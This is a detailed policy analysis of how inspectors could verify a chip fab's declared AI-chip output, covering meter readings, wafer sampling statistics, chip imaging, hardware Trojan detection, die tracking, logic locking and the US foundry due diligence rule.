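Much of a fab's electricity goes on keeping the building ready for work. Fans change the cleanroom air about a hundred times an hour, and chillers and heaters control its temperature and humidity. The machines' pumps, purge gas and water-bath heaters also run whether or not there are wafers to process, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab*. The consulting firm McKinsey found that energy costs stay fairly stable when production falls.

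The industry rule of thumb for the fixed share is 70 percent. Ehm, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation for an Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing Network*, modelled a fab at the German chipmaker Infineon and estimated about 90 percent. They had meter readings only for whole buildings, so they used the model to estimate how the energy was divided among machines, calibrating it and checking it against measurements from a few machines. They simulated only two simplified products.

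An advanced fab may use energy differently from Infineon's. Ion implantation and oxidation used the most energy in the model, but the lithography scanner uses the most at three nanometres, according to an imec analysis published by SEMI (2024). *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* (Rolin, 2025) lists most machines at 5 to 50 kilowatts and an EUV scanner at up to a megawatt.

If 70 to 90 percent of the load is fixed, a 1 percent rise in wafer starts would raise electricity use by only 0.1 to 0.3 percent. At the model fab, that is 120 to 370 kilowatts, less than an EUV scanner can draw. Ordinary changes would easily hide it:

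- Weather: Rolin's figures for a 28-nanometre fab imply that chillers cause nearly a fifth of the emissions from running its machines and utilities. If they take a similar share of the electricity, a 2 percent change in their load would move the total by more than 0.3 percent.
- Efficiency measures: TSMC's energy-saving projects in 2025 saved about 900 gigawatt-hours a year, or 3 percent of its electricity.
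- Standby settings: SEMI has published standards that let idle machines and their pumps use less power. TSMC saved 85 gigawatt-hours by letting 2,444 backup units for treating exhaust gas sleep until needed. In the long run, such settings should make electricity use follow production more closely, but each change resets the baseline.

Suppose inspectors corrected for all this and could predict the model fab's monthly electricity use with a standard error of 1 percent. An alarm set at three times that error would respond to a 3 percent rise, which would take 3,000 to 9,000 extra wafers a month. Inspectors could also add up the monthly differences between measured and predicted use, but for an even chance of detecting 300 hidden wafers a month they would need more than eight years of readings if 70 percent of the load were fixed, and 75 years if 90 percent were. For the same chance within one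 year, they would have to predict the monthly load to within about 0.1 to 0.35 percent.

A meter on each scanner would exclude most of the fixed load. It might even show a separate rise in power for each wafer and so roughly count exposures, though there seems to be no published test of this.

Water use and exhaust gas should vary more with production, because machines use much of the water and emit much of the gas while processing wafers. But a fab also uses a lot of water that never touches a wafer. Gallagher (2025), in slides from imec, divides the water used for a 28-nanometre wafer into ultrapure water, general service water and top-up for the cooling towers. TSMC recycled about 319 million cubic metres of water in 2025, 2.5 times its tap water intake, so a fab could make a few hidden wafers without drawing more tap water by recycling slightly more.

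For exhaust, the most useful public figures cover fluorinated gases, which fabs use for etching and cleaning chambers. TSMC's figures imply emissions equivalent to about 140 kilograms of carbon dioxide per 85-layer wafer. The company destroys 96 percent of these gases before they leave the building. If that share fell to 95 percent, emissions would rise by a quarter with no change in production. Inspectors would therefore do better to meter the gas going into the machines.

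| Measure | Model fab per month | Most that 300 hidden wafers would add | Ordinary change that could hide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV exposures | 600,000 | 1% | Repeats rising from 2% to 3% |
| Electricity | 88 GWh | 0.1–0.3% | Efficiency projects that save 3% a year |
| Tap water | 390,000 m³ | 1% | Slightly more recycling |
| Fluorinated gas emissions | 4,200 tonnes CO₂ equivalent | 1% | Treatment falling from 96% to 95%, which adds 25% |

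### Estimating a fab's output from its energy use

No published study seems to have inferred a fab's output from its meter readings and reported the error. *Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs* (Pillai, 2011) comes closest. It pooled 27 survey responses from fabs in 1997, 2007 and 2011. The least efficient fab used more than five times as much energy per unit of output as the most efficient. Larger fabs used less per unit, and differences in output accounted for 76 percent of the variation.

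The relationship Pillai used to explain energy use can also be used to estimate a fab's output from its energy use. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that such an estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Inspectors could do better by comparing a fab with its own past, but that has limits too. In the Infineon data that Ehm and colleagues used, the number of wafers rose slightly while total energy use fell slightly, probably because the building became more efficient.

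Electricity monitoring is better suited to the coarser question of whether a fab has shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using it for this, along with satellite images. Inspectors would have to define a shutdown carefully, because by the estimates above, a fab that stopped making wafers but left its machines on standby would still use 70 to 90 percent of its normal electricity, and it could resume production almost at once. An agreement would need to require the fab to switch the machines off, which would reduce electricity use enough for any meter to show. Ehm and colleagues note that a machine that has been switched off can take up to a week to return to working condition, so inspectors would also have some warning of a restart.

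## What can testing a sample of wafers and dies prove?

Meters and records describe a fab's output as a whole. Inspectors could also identify a few hundred individual wafers and dies and use them to judge whether the rest match the declaration. The result would depend on how they chose the sample and how well they could identify each chip.

### How many wafers to draw

If a share f of the wafers is undeclared, one random draw misses with a probability of 1 − f. The chance that n draws catch at least one undeclared wafer is therefore:

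chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the model fab runs 300 hidden wafers a month alongside its 30,000 declared ones, so f is about 1 percent. Inspectors who draw 100 wafers have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one hidden wafer, and they need about 300 draws for a 95 percent chance. In general, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/f draws. If the fab instead printed AI dies on 1,000 of the 20,000 wafers it books as phone and server chips, inspectors would need about 60 draws from that group. Catching a hidden run of one lot a month would take about 3,600 draws.

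Hidden runs of a given size are harder to find in larger fabs. In a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, 300 hidden wafers are 0.3 percent of the total, and inspectors would need about 1,000 draws. But draws add up over time. Inspectors who took 300 wafers a month from the model fab would have 3,600 after a year, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching a hidden run of one lot every month.

A fab hiding 1 percent of its wafers would pass a test of 300 samples only one time in 20, but this does not mean that a fab that passes has a 95 percent chance of being honest. If clerical errors left one wafer in a thousand off an honest fab's list, a sample of 300 would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them, so inspectors would need a way to resolve innocent mismatches quickly.

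### Where to draw them

The formula works only if the pool inspectors draw from includes the hidden wafers. If inspectors choose from a list the fab supplies, they can't select a wafer the fab left off it, however many they draw. Sampling finished stock is nearly as bad, because the fab can ship hidden wafers as soon as they are done and leave only declared ones in the storeroom.

Inspectors would do better to sample pods in transit. A hidden wafer has to go through the fab's machines for weeks and return to a scanner for every layer, so inspectors could pick a scanner and a time at random and take one wafer from the next pod to arrive. This would also work against a fab that rushed its hidden lots and so kept only about 260 hidden wafers in the building at once. Those would be 0.35 percent of the work in progress, so inspectors sampling from everything on the floor would need about 870 wafers.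 Inspectors sampling at the scanners would still need only about 300, because a rushed wafer visits the scanners as often as a slow one.

Inspectors should take one wafer from each pod, because the wafers in a lot normally share the same history. If they emptied 12 pods to get 300 wafers, they would have only about an 11 percent chance of finding the hidden run. A fab could also keep its hidden pods in storage while inspectors were near the scanners, so they would have to take some of the sample from the storage racks.

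### How to tell what a wafer is

The easiest check is to read the number engraved on the wafer and look it up in the declaration. A camera can do this in seconds, and the wafer can go straight back into production. It is also the only check that would help find extra wafers of a declared design, because they look the same as the declared ones under any microscope. A fab could engrave a hidden wafer with a declared wafer's number, and a sample of 300 would be unlikely to include both. Inspectors could instead compare where they found a sampled wafer with where the fab's filed records placed its number at that moment. If the records placed it in an etching machine at the other end of the building, one of the two wafers with that number would be a fake.

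A camera or an optical microscope can show the size of the dies and the arrangement of their largest blocks. Visible light cannot resolve details much smaller than about 200 nanometres, so it cannot show individual transistors, but a large array of identical processing cores is easy to see. Inspectors could also check unfinished wafers if they compared them only with the design of the layers printed so far, though wafers in their first days of production would show almost nothing. Because silicon is transparent to infrared light, inspectors could photograph a finished die from the back, again without fine detail.

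Electrical tests work only near the end of production, when the wiring is complete. The tester's probes match one design's contact pads, so an AI die declared as a phone chip would not line up with the phone chip's probes. A test can also read any identity code stored in the die. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) recommend routine electrical testing because it is cheap and does no damage, but they warn that a circuit designed to respond only to a rare input could pass the tests.

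To see individual transistors and wires, inspectors would need an electron microscope. It resolves a few nanometres, but electrons barely penetrate the chip, so technicians have to strip it layer by layer, which destroys it, as Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The fab could lose little saleable product if inspectors examined dies that had failed their electrical test. These normally have the same pattern as dies that pass, and the model fab rejects 352,000 AI dies a month. But rejects are finished dies, so the problem of the pool applies to them too. To examine wafers drawn from pods in transit, inspectors would have to destroy some that could have been sold.

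X-rays can image the inside of a chip without stripping away its layers. In ptychography, the sharpest method, the sample moves through an X-ray beam in small overlapping steps, and a computer reconstructs an image from how the rays scatter at each step. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, used it to image part of a commercial chip at a record resolution of 4 nanometres. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and researchers had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though an upgrade to the institute's synchrotron, the ring-shaped accelerator that produces the X-rays, could in theory reduce this to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

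A variant called laminography tilts the chip instead, so nobody has to cut out a sample. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) reports two scans of a 16-nanometre chip. A coarse scan of an area 300 micrometres square, at a resolution of 500 nanometres, took 30 hours. A fine scan of a spot 40 micrometres wide, at 19 nanometres, took 60 hours. The team also replaced a small part of one wiring layer in the design file with a false pattern, and software that compared the file with the X-ray image found the mismatch. The method still does some damage, because technicians must first polish the chip down to a thickness of 20 micrometres, according to HEXUS. The microscope also accepts chips only up to 1.2 centimetres square, so inspectors would have to cut up an 800-square-millimetre AI die.

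These machines are getting faster. In 2026 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States announced an X-ray microscope that takes about an hour to make a three-dimensional image that used to take up to a day. It achieved a resolution below 20 nanometres in a microelectronics sample, according to ASNT's *New X-Ray Microscope Cuts 3D Imaging Time*. *The hard X-ray ptychography endstation at the Taiwan Photon Source* (2026) describes a substantial upgrade at a synchrotron in Hsinchu, the Taiwanese city where TSMC has its headquarters. But the Swiss group's own paper, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), described high-resolution X-ray imaging as too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

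An inspectorate might prefer its own X-ray machine to waiting for time at a synchrotron. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, built one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by converting an electron microscope into an X-ray source. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres in just over 10 hours, which had taken about 240 hours with their previous detector. The chip came from a 130-nanometre process, several generations older than those used for AI, and they had to thin it until only six layers of circuitry remained. They write that the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories.

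Laboratories rarely publish prices for such work, so the table lists the equipment needed and the silicon lost instead. The first three rows are estimates based on general practice.

| Method | Time | Main cost | Smallest feature | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wafer's number | Seconds | A camera | About a millimetre | Whether the wafer is on the list |
| Optical microscope | Minutes | A microscope inside the cleanroom | About 200 nm | Die size and main blocks |
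| Electrical test | Seconds to minutes per die | A tester, and probes for each design | None | Whether the die behaves as declared |
| Electron microscope | 23 to 53 hours for 1 to 2 mm², plus preparation | The die | A few nm | Individual circuits, layer by layer |
| Laboratory X-rays | 10 hours for 1,200 µm³ | The die, which must be thinned | 75–80 nm | Wiring of older chips in three dimensions |
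| Synchrotron X-rays | 1 to 60 hours for a tiny spot | Usually the die, and time at an accelerator | 4–20 nm | Wiring in three dimensions |

Inspectors would probably photograph every wafer they sampled and read its identification number, but send only a few to an electron microscope. Expensive methods such as electron microscopy would be most useful when a cheater had disguised a hidden chip, for example by giving it the same outline as a declared chip or putting it on a shared mask. A chiplet on a shared mask would appear on every wafer made with that mask, so inspectors would need only one wafer of each product to find it.

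### The Bochum experiment

The best evidence on matching real chips to their layouts comes from a group in Bochum, Germany. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether a chip designer could detect hardware Trojans added during manufacturing. They used four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Each consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that designers pick from a library, each performing one logical operation.

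The "red team" could not alter the finished chips, so it altered their design files instead, which made the chips differ from the files as if a fab had tampered with them. Of the ten changes to each file, four made it look as if a fab had replaced filler with a working cell, and six as if it had replaced one cell with another. The "blue team", which did not know where the changes were, milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the files cell by cell. The 65-nanometre chip alone took 4,225 pictures, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

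| Process | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. Dirt caused some of those false alarms, since a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells at that size. Puschner and colleagues think a cleaner laboratory, a better microscope and improved software would help.

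Searching a whole AI die this way would be impractical. At the speed and error rate of the 28-nanometre test, photographing one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die would take one microscope nearly three and a half years and produce about 300,000 false alarms. Some electron microscopes are built for chips and work faster, but AI chips have much smaller features than the four chips in the experiment.

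Inspectors looking for undeclared production have an easier task, because they need only tell whether a die is a different chip. A square of the 28-nanometre chip measuring a tenth of a millimetre on each side holds about 15,000 cells, and the microscope could photograph it in about 22 minutes. The software would flag about four of those cells by mistake if the die matched its layout, and most of them if it were another chip. Different chips can contain the same blocks of memory, so inspectors would have to check several squares, but even a crude comparison would leave little doubt. The comparison would still miss an AI chip that a customer had registered as some other kind of processor, because every die would match the filed layout.

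### Changes that the images miss

Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier experiment, re-examined its images to find out why the blue team had missed three cells. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the small metal plugs that connect it to the wiring above, and averaged up to 50 examples of each type to reduce noise. They scored how similar cells of the same width but different function looked, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.5 for the 28-nanometre process and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older ones.

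Five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library were indistinguishable, with a score of 1, as was one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The closest pairs at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. A sharper picture of the same layer would not separate them, because their vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in more advanced processes, though they had only one library from each of the four processes. Techniques that show how the fab has treated the silicon might tell some of the pairs apart, but using them across a whole die would be expensive.

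Their method found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three that the blue team had missed. It cut the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres, however, it raised more than 5,000 false alarms because it misclassified bright spots in the images as vias.

Researchers simulated an attack on a small open-source processor by swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version of its design. The altered cells looked the same as the originals, but the processor then gave every program the highest level of access. The researchers did not manufacture the chip.

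Swapping two cells would not turn a phone chip into an AI chip, so these results do little to weaken a search for undeclared designs. They would matter more if an agreement required AI chips to contain circuits that limit or report their use. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspectors could look for such circuits in their samples. A fab might be able to disable one by swapping a few cells, and a sampled die would still appear to match its registered layout. Electrical tests might reveal the change if inspectors knew which function to test.

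Designers can prevent this kind of swap by not using the cell types in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues barred those nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An inspectorate could make this a condition of registering an AI chip, which would protect the required circuits from a dishonest fab. It would not help if the designer was cooperating with the fab and had registered a layout in which a required circuit never worked.

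## Can chips be followed from the fab through packaging and test?

A hidden die is of little use until someone has tested it, cut it out of the wafer and mounted it beside memory. Other companies often do some of that work, so a chip missing from the fab's declaration could still appear in their records. Nobody seems to have published an audit of these steps for AI chips, so this section's account of the handovers relies on general industry practice.

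### From finished wafer to finished chip

A finished wafer goes first to a tester, which may belong to the foundry, the packager or a specialist test company. After this test, companies count dies as well as wafers. The customer usually owns the wafers by this stage, even if they stay in the foundry's storeroom.

Many wafers then go into storage before packaging. Chip companies keep stocks of unpackaged dies, called die banks, when memory or packaging capacity is short or when they are unsure what will sell. Dies stored in dry nitrogen stay usable for years. The dies that Huawei allegedly obtained through Sophgo left TSMC unpackaged, according to the House Select Committee on China.

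If the model fab's customers kept three months of AI dies in stock, they would hold about 864,000 dies on 30,000 wafers, or 1,200 boxes of 25. Three hundred hidden wafers would fill 12 boxes. A fab could record those wafers as scrap in January and have them packaged the following year, after inspectors had closed January's accounts. Inspectors would therefore have to count and seal die banks wherever they were stored, including in customers' warehouses in other countries.

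The packaging plant grinds the back of each wafer to thin it, cuts it into dies and mounts the good ones beside their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A final test then sorts the finished chips by speed and rejects the failures.

| Stage | Who holds the chips | What the holder counts | How dies could leave the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Foundry or test company | Wafers, working dies | Good dies marked as failures |
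| Die bank | Foundry, packager or customer | Boxes, wafers | Stock that nobody declares |
| Shipment to packager | Carrier | Boxes | Extra boxes, false destination |
| Thinning and cutting | Packager | Dies picked from each wafer | Good dies recorded as broken |
| Joining with memory | Packager, sometimes the foundry itself | Dies, memory stacks and bases used | Chips booked as another product |
| Final test | Packager or test company | Working and failed chips | Good chips recorded as failures |

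Inspectors could compare the foundry's shipments with the packager's receipts, then account for every die the packager mounted, broke or kept. They could also count the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that go into the packages. If each AI die needed six HBM stacks, the 8,600 dies from 300 hidden wafers would need about 52,000 stacks a month, 3 percent more than the model fab's declared AI production. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most HBM, so their sales records would be outside the control of a government in Taiwan or China. But a cheat could draw on an old stockpile of HBM or design the chip to use ordinary memory.

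### How a die carries its identity

Fabs routinely engrave a number on each wafer, but it is lost during packaging. Grinding removes a mark on the back, and sawing separates a mark on the front from the dies. To follow chips past that point, inspectors would need an identifier inside each die.

Most large processors carry an electronic chip identity. During the wafer test, the tester permanently alters tiny fuses in the die to record its lot, wafer and position. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* quotes John Carulli of the test-equipment maker Advantest, who says testers already mark dies with these identities. Many small and analogue chips have none.

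In the same article, Lee Harrison of the design-software company Siemens EDA explains that the test programme gives a die its identity code once it has passed, because there is no point in identifying a bad one. A fab that falsely failed a good die could therefore leave it without a code, and the list of issued codes would still look complete. An agreement could require the tester to give every die a code before testing it. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, another maker of test equipment, says software sometimes reviews the results afterwards and rejects dies that had passed, so inspectors would also have to track cancelled codes.

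Packaging can also make chips harder to follow. Basoco gives the example of a package with ten chiplets, each with its own code, where some codes may be unreadable once the packager has stacked the chiplets. The packager would have to record which dies went into which package, but experts told Semiconductor Engineering that assembly plants lag behind fabs in tracing parts.

A chip can also have a physical fingerprint, which engineers call a physically unclonable function (PUF). In one common type, the chip reads a block of its own memory just after power-up. Microscopic differences between transistors make each memory cell settle at 0 or 1, and the resulting pattern varies between chips but stays nearly the same for any one chip. Some security chips use PUFs, though no public source shows foundries and packagers using them to track AI chips. Despite the name, researchers in Berlin used an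 ion beam to make a working clone of such a fingerprint in 2013. A bigger problem for inspectors is that nobody would have a record of an undeclared chip's fingerprint.

The most ambitious proposal is a chain of signed digital certificates. Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions, a consultancy, sets out the steps in the Semiconductor Engineering article:

1. The foundry signs a certificate for each wafer or die, with the lot, the process and the test results.
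2. The packager signs one for each package, with its own test data and a link to the foundry's certificate.
3. The board maker and the final assembler do the same, each linking back to the step before.

Anyone who receives a chip can check the signatures and confirm that the chip holds the matching secret key. If a part fails later, its supplier can cancel the certificate.

The industry has no common system for tracking chips from the fab through packaging and test, though some companies run private ones. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions puts the cost of hosting a shared ledger at $100,000 or more for each factory. Melissa Grupen-Shemansky, SEMI's chief technology officer, says that nobody has yet developed a way to track a chip through its whole life with a global identity, and that companies disagree about whether one would be worth the risk.

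Inspectors want to stop real chips from leaving the supply chain undeclared, but certificates are designed to keep fake ones out. A hidden die could go through packaging without a certificate if the packager was willing to mount it. Under Katsioulas's scheme, the designer controls the root key that makes certificates valid, so a dishonest designer could issue as many as it liked. An inspectorate would have to hold the root key itself and require packagers to refuse any die without a certificate. An inspector who then found an uncertified chip in a data centre would have strong evidence of undeclared production. Carulli thinks such a system should miss no more than one die in a million, which at the model fab would mean one unexplained die every three or four months.

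### The American rule on foundries and packagers

The United States has already required packagers to vouch for what foundries produce. The requirement comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect that January. The bureau explained that a foundry cannot always tell what it is making. A contract may forbid it to study the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file. A customer can also order dies just below a limit and have another company build them into a package that exceeds it.

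The bureau therefore based the rule on facts that companies could verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager knows what went into the package. Foundries and packagers must presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a restricted AI chip and needs an export licence. As first written, the rule let them overcome that presumption in any of three ways:

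- An approved or authorized designer vouches for the chip. Approved designers have passed a government review. Authorized status is temporary and covers companies based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, with no parent company in China.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests to its transistor count.
- An approved OSAT, one of the packaging and test contractors that the bureau has reviewed, packages the chip and attests to the count.

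The whole package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, adds that the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limit.

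Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. At the same density, the limit of 30 billion transistors would take up about 300 square millimetres, so the model fab's phone die would pass easily and its AI die would not. Because the limit applies to the whole package, a designer cannot avoid it by splitting one large die into several small ones that are packaged side by side. Checks at the packager can therefore catch some split designs that inspection at the fab would miss.

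| Company | What it must provide | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Vetting information about its designers; transistor counts for chips it packages and vouches for | The bureau; its own export records |
| Authorized designer | Information on itself and its customers, including a vetting form | The foundry, which reports it to the bureau |
| Approved designer | An application for review, then a statement of the chip's performance | The bureau, then the foundry |
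| Approved OSAT | An application for review, then the transistor count and whether the package has HBM | The bureau, then the foundry |

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the vetting form and the foundry's duty to pass it on. CSIS points out that this makes foundries the main collectors of information about their own customers and doubts the bureau has the capacity to enforce the rule fully.

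The rule is still in force, although its status was unclear for about 18 months. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by the broader AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the government said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The House committee wrote in August 2026 that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry rule, but it feared that some might decide they no longer had to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

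In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packagers now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

### What a packager's word is worth

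The November rule also limited when packagers can vouch for chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that attestations from foundries and approved OSATs no longer suffice if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or certain other countries.

Chinese designers had depended on those attestations. CSIS noted in 2025 that these designers could not become approved or authorized and that no Chinese OSAT had approval, so it advised them to use approved packagers outside China. It also cited reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders packaged at plants in China, even plants owned by approved companies. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the packaging route had let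 Chinese designers obtain high-performance processors. According to 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the US government wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI designs into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit.

None of these accounts names a packager that lied. A packager could count every transistor correctly even if its customer planned to link many small packages together on a circuit board. The bureau closed the route based on where the designer was located rather than how reliable the packager was, which suggests that it trusted packagers to describe a package but not to know who wanted it or why.

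Inspectors would need less from a packager, because an accurate die count would be useful whatever the customer intended. But the packager would have to be independent of the foundry, and it often isn't. Samsung, a foundry, is among the 24 approved OSATs that 이형두 mentions, and TSMC packages many of the largest AI chips itself. A Chinese packager would answer to the same government as SMIC. In those cases, inspectors would need their own people or instruments in the packaging plant.

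The November rule's presumption against every advanced chip also disrupted deliveries of ordinary ones. TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including phone chips, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reported that TSMC had also held some orders from non-Chinese designers. An industry insider told the Financial Times that phone chips would probably get licences, but with delays. An agreement that presumed every advanced die to be an AI chip would need enough reviewers to clear the ordinary ones quickly.

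### Locks that only the designer can open

Chip designers who fear that a foundry will overbuild, or make extra chips to sell, can use passive or active metering. In passive metering, the simplest defence, the designer registers each chip's identity and looks for duplicate or unknown chips on the market. Active metering makes the extra chips useless. When the foundry first switches on a chip, the chip's physical fingerprint puts it into one of an enormous number of internal states, nearly all of which leave it unable to work. The foundry reads the state and sends it to the designer, and only the designer can calculate the inputs that will get the chip out of that state. The designer can then count working chips by counting requests.

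Logic locking uses a secret key instead. The designer adds gates that make the chip compute incorrectly unless the right key is present, and loads the key into the chip's memory after manufacture. The foundry has the complete layout but not the key.

In 2015, researchers at Princeton University published an attack on this kind of lock. The attacker needs the circuit, which a foundry can extract from the layout, and one unlocked chip, which it may be able to buy. Software finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs, and the attacker feeds that input to the unlocked chip. The real output rules out every key that would have produced a different one. This is repeated until all the remaining keys behave identically. The attack unlocked 418 of the 441 circuits the researchers tried, which were protected by six published methods.

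Designers responded with locks where each test rules out very few keys, but other researchers found ways to identify the added circuitry and strip it out. Some have read keys from working chips by shining a laser through the silicon. The 2015 attack was tested on circuits that were tiny compared with an AI processor, and it is much harder if the designer blocks access to the chip's internal test connections. A good lock might therefore still deter a foundry that wanted to steal a few thousand chips for profit.

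A designer colluding with the foundry would supply the keys, so an inspectorate would have to take over that role. Each AI chip would contain the inspectorate's public key and start only after receiving a code that the inspectorate had signed for that chip's fingerprint. Dies hidden in a die bank or written off as scrap would be useless without a code, and the inspectorate would know how many codes it had issued.

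The designer would still design the lock and could include a secret way around it, which reviewers would have to find in the design. The foundry could also print the hidden chips from a second mask set that left out the lock. Governments would object because a foreign body that could refuse to activate a country's chips would have power over its data centres as well as its fabs.

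## What could inspectors do inside a working cleanroom?

Locks and certificates act on a chip only after it has left the fab. Inspectors inside the fab could look for hidden wafers while the fab is still processing them. The procedure described here is inferred from general industry practice, and the times in the calculations are assumptions.

### What a visitor sees

A visitor to a modern fab first puts on a hood, coverall, boots, gloves and mask, because people shed skin flakes and fibres that can ruin a chip. The cleanroom consists of long aisles of closed machines. Overhead vehicles lower each pod of wafers onto a shelf at the front of a machine, which opens the pod against its own wall so that the wafers are never exposed to the room's air. Few people work on the floor, since engineers monitor most of the machines from elsewhere.

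Many of the machines use dangerous chemicals, such as silane, which can catch fire when it touches air, and arsine, which is deadly in small amounts. Inspectors would need safety training and would have to leave if a gas alarm went off. A host could set off a false alarm to clear the building, so an agreement should let inspectors keep watching the exits during an evacuation.

Inspectors would learn very little by walking the aisles, because an undeclared lot travels on the same rails and in the same kind of pod as a declared one. Even when a pod is made of clear plastic, the wafers lie flat in a stack, so only their edges are visible.

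### Freezing the transport system

Inspectors could learn far more if the fab stopped moving its pods for a set time. A visit might go like this:

1. Inspectors take up posts at the exits, and the fab halts its transport vehicles. Machines finish the wafers they have already loaded, but no pod changes place.
2. Inspectors read the electronic tag on every pod, note its position and compare the results with a list of lots that the fab filed before it knew about the visit.
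3. They pick some pods at random. A sorting station, an enclosed robot that fabs already use to rearrange wafers, opens each pod and reads the number engraved on every wafer. Inspectors photograph one wafer from each pod to check the size of its dies.
4. They read the codes on the photomasks in the store and in the scanners, and compare them with the register.
5. They put seals on any machines the fab has declared idle, so that a broken seal would later reveal secret use. Then they walk through the building with the declared floor plan, checking machines' serial numbers and looking for rails, doors or storage racks that are missing from it.

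The model fab has about 75,000 wafers in progress, or 3,000 full pods. Ten inspectors who each read one pod's tag every 20 seconds would read them all in about 100 minutes, if the cranes in the storage racks brought the stored pods to a reader. Opening every pod would take one sorting station 250 hours, at five minutes per pod.

Inspectors would usually need to open only a random selection of pods. Based on the wafer count, a hidden run of 300 wafers a month would fill about 36 pods. If the fab had listed those pods as phone chips, inspectors who opened 240 of the 3,000 pods would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Five sorting stations could open the 240 pods in four hours, and transport could restart sooner if inspectors first set the chosen pods aside under seal.

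Freezing the pods would also help inspectors expose a copied wafer number, because after finding the copy they could go to the pod where the fab's list placed the genuine wafer and find that one too.

Baker sketched a similar set of measures for cutting-edge fabs as a hypothetical, not a policy proposal. The measures are reports on chips and machines, searches for undeclared machines, checks of the building against its declared design, instruments on the production line and permanent monitoring of the exits. He also considered inspecting the chipmaking machines themselves, but thought this might be much harder, disrupt production more and raise stronger concerns about secrecy.

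### How long could the pods stand still?

After certain steps, a fab has to start the next one within a set time, or air reacts with the exposed surface and leftover chemicals damage the pattern. These queue-time limits range from under an hour to a day or more, and filling the wafer pods with nitrogen can extend some of them. The fab could list its urgent pods, and inspectors could let those move on after checking them. Inspectors would have to open some of these pods too, since a cheating fab would have reason to list its hidden lots as urgent.

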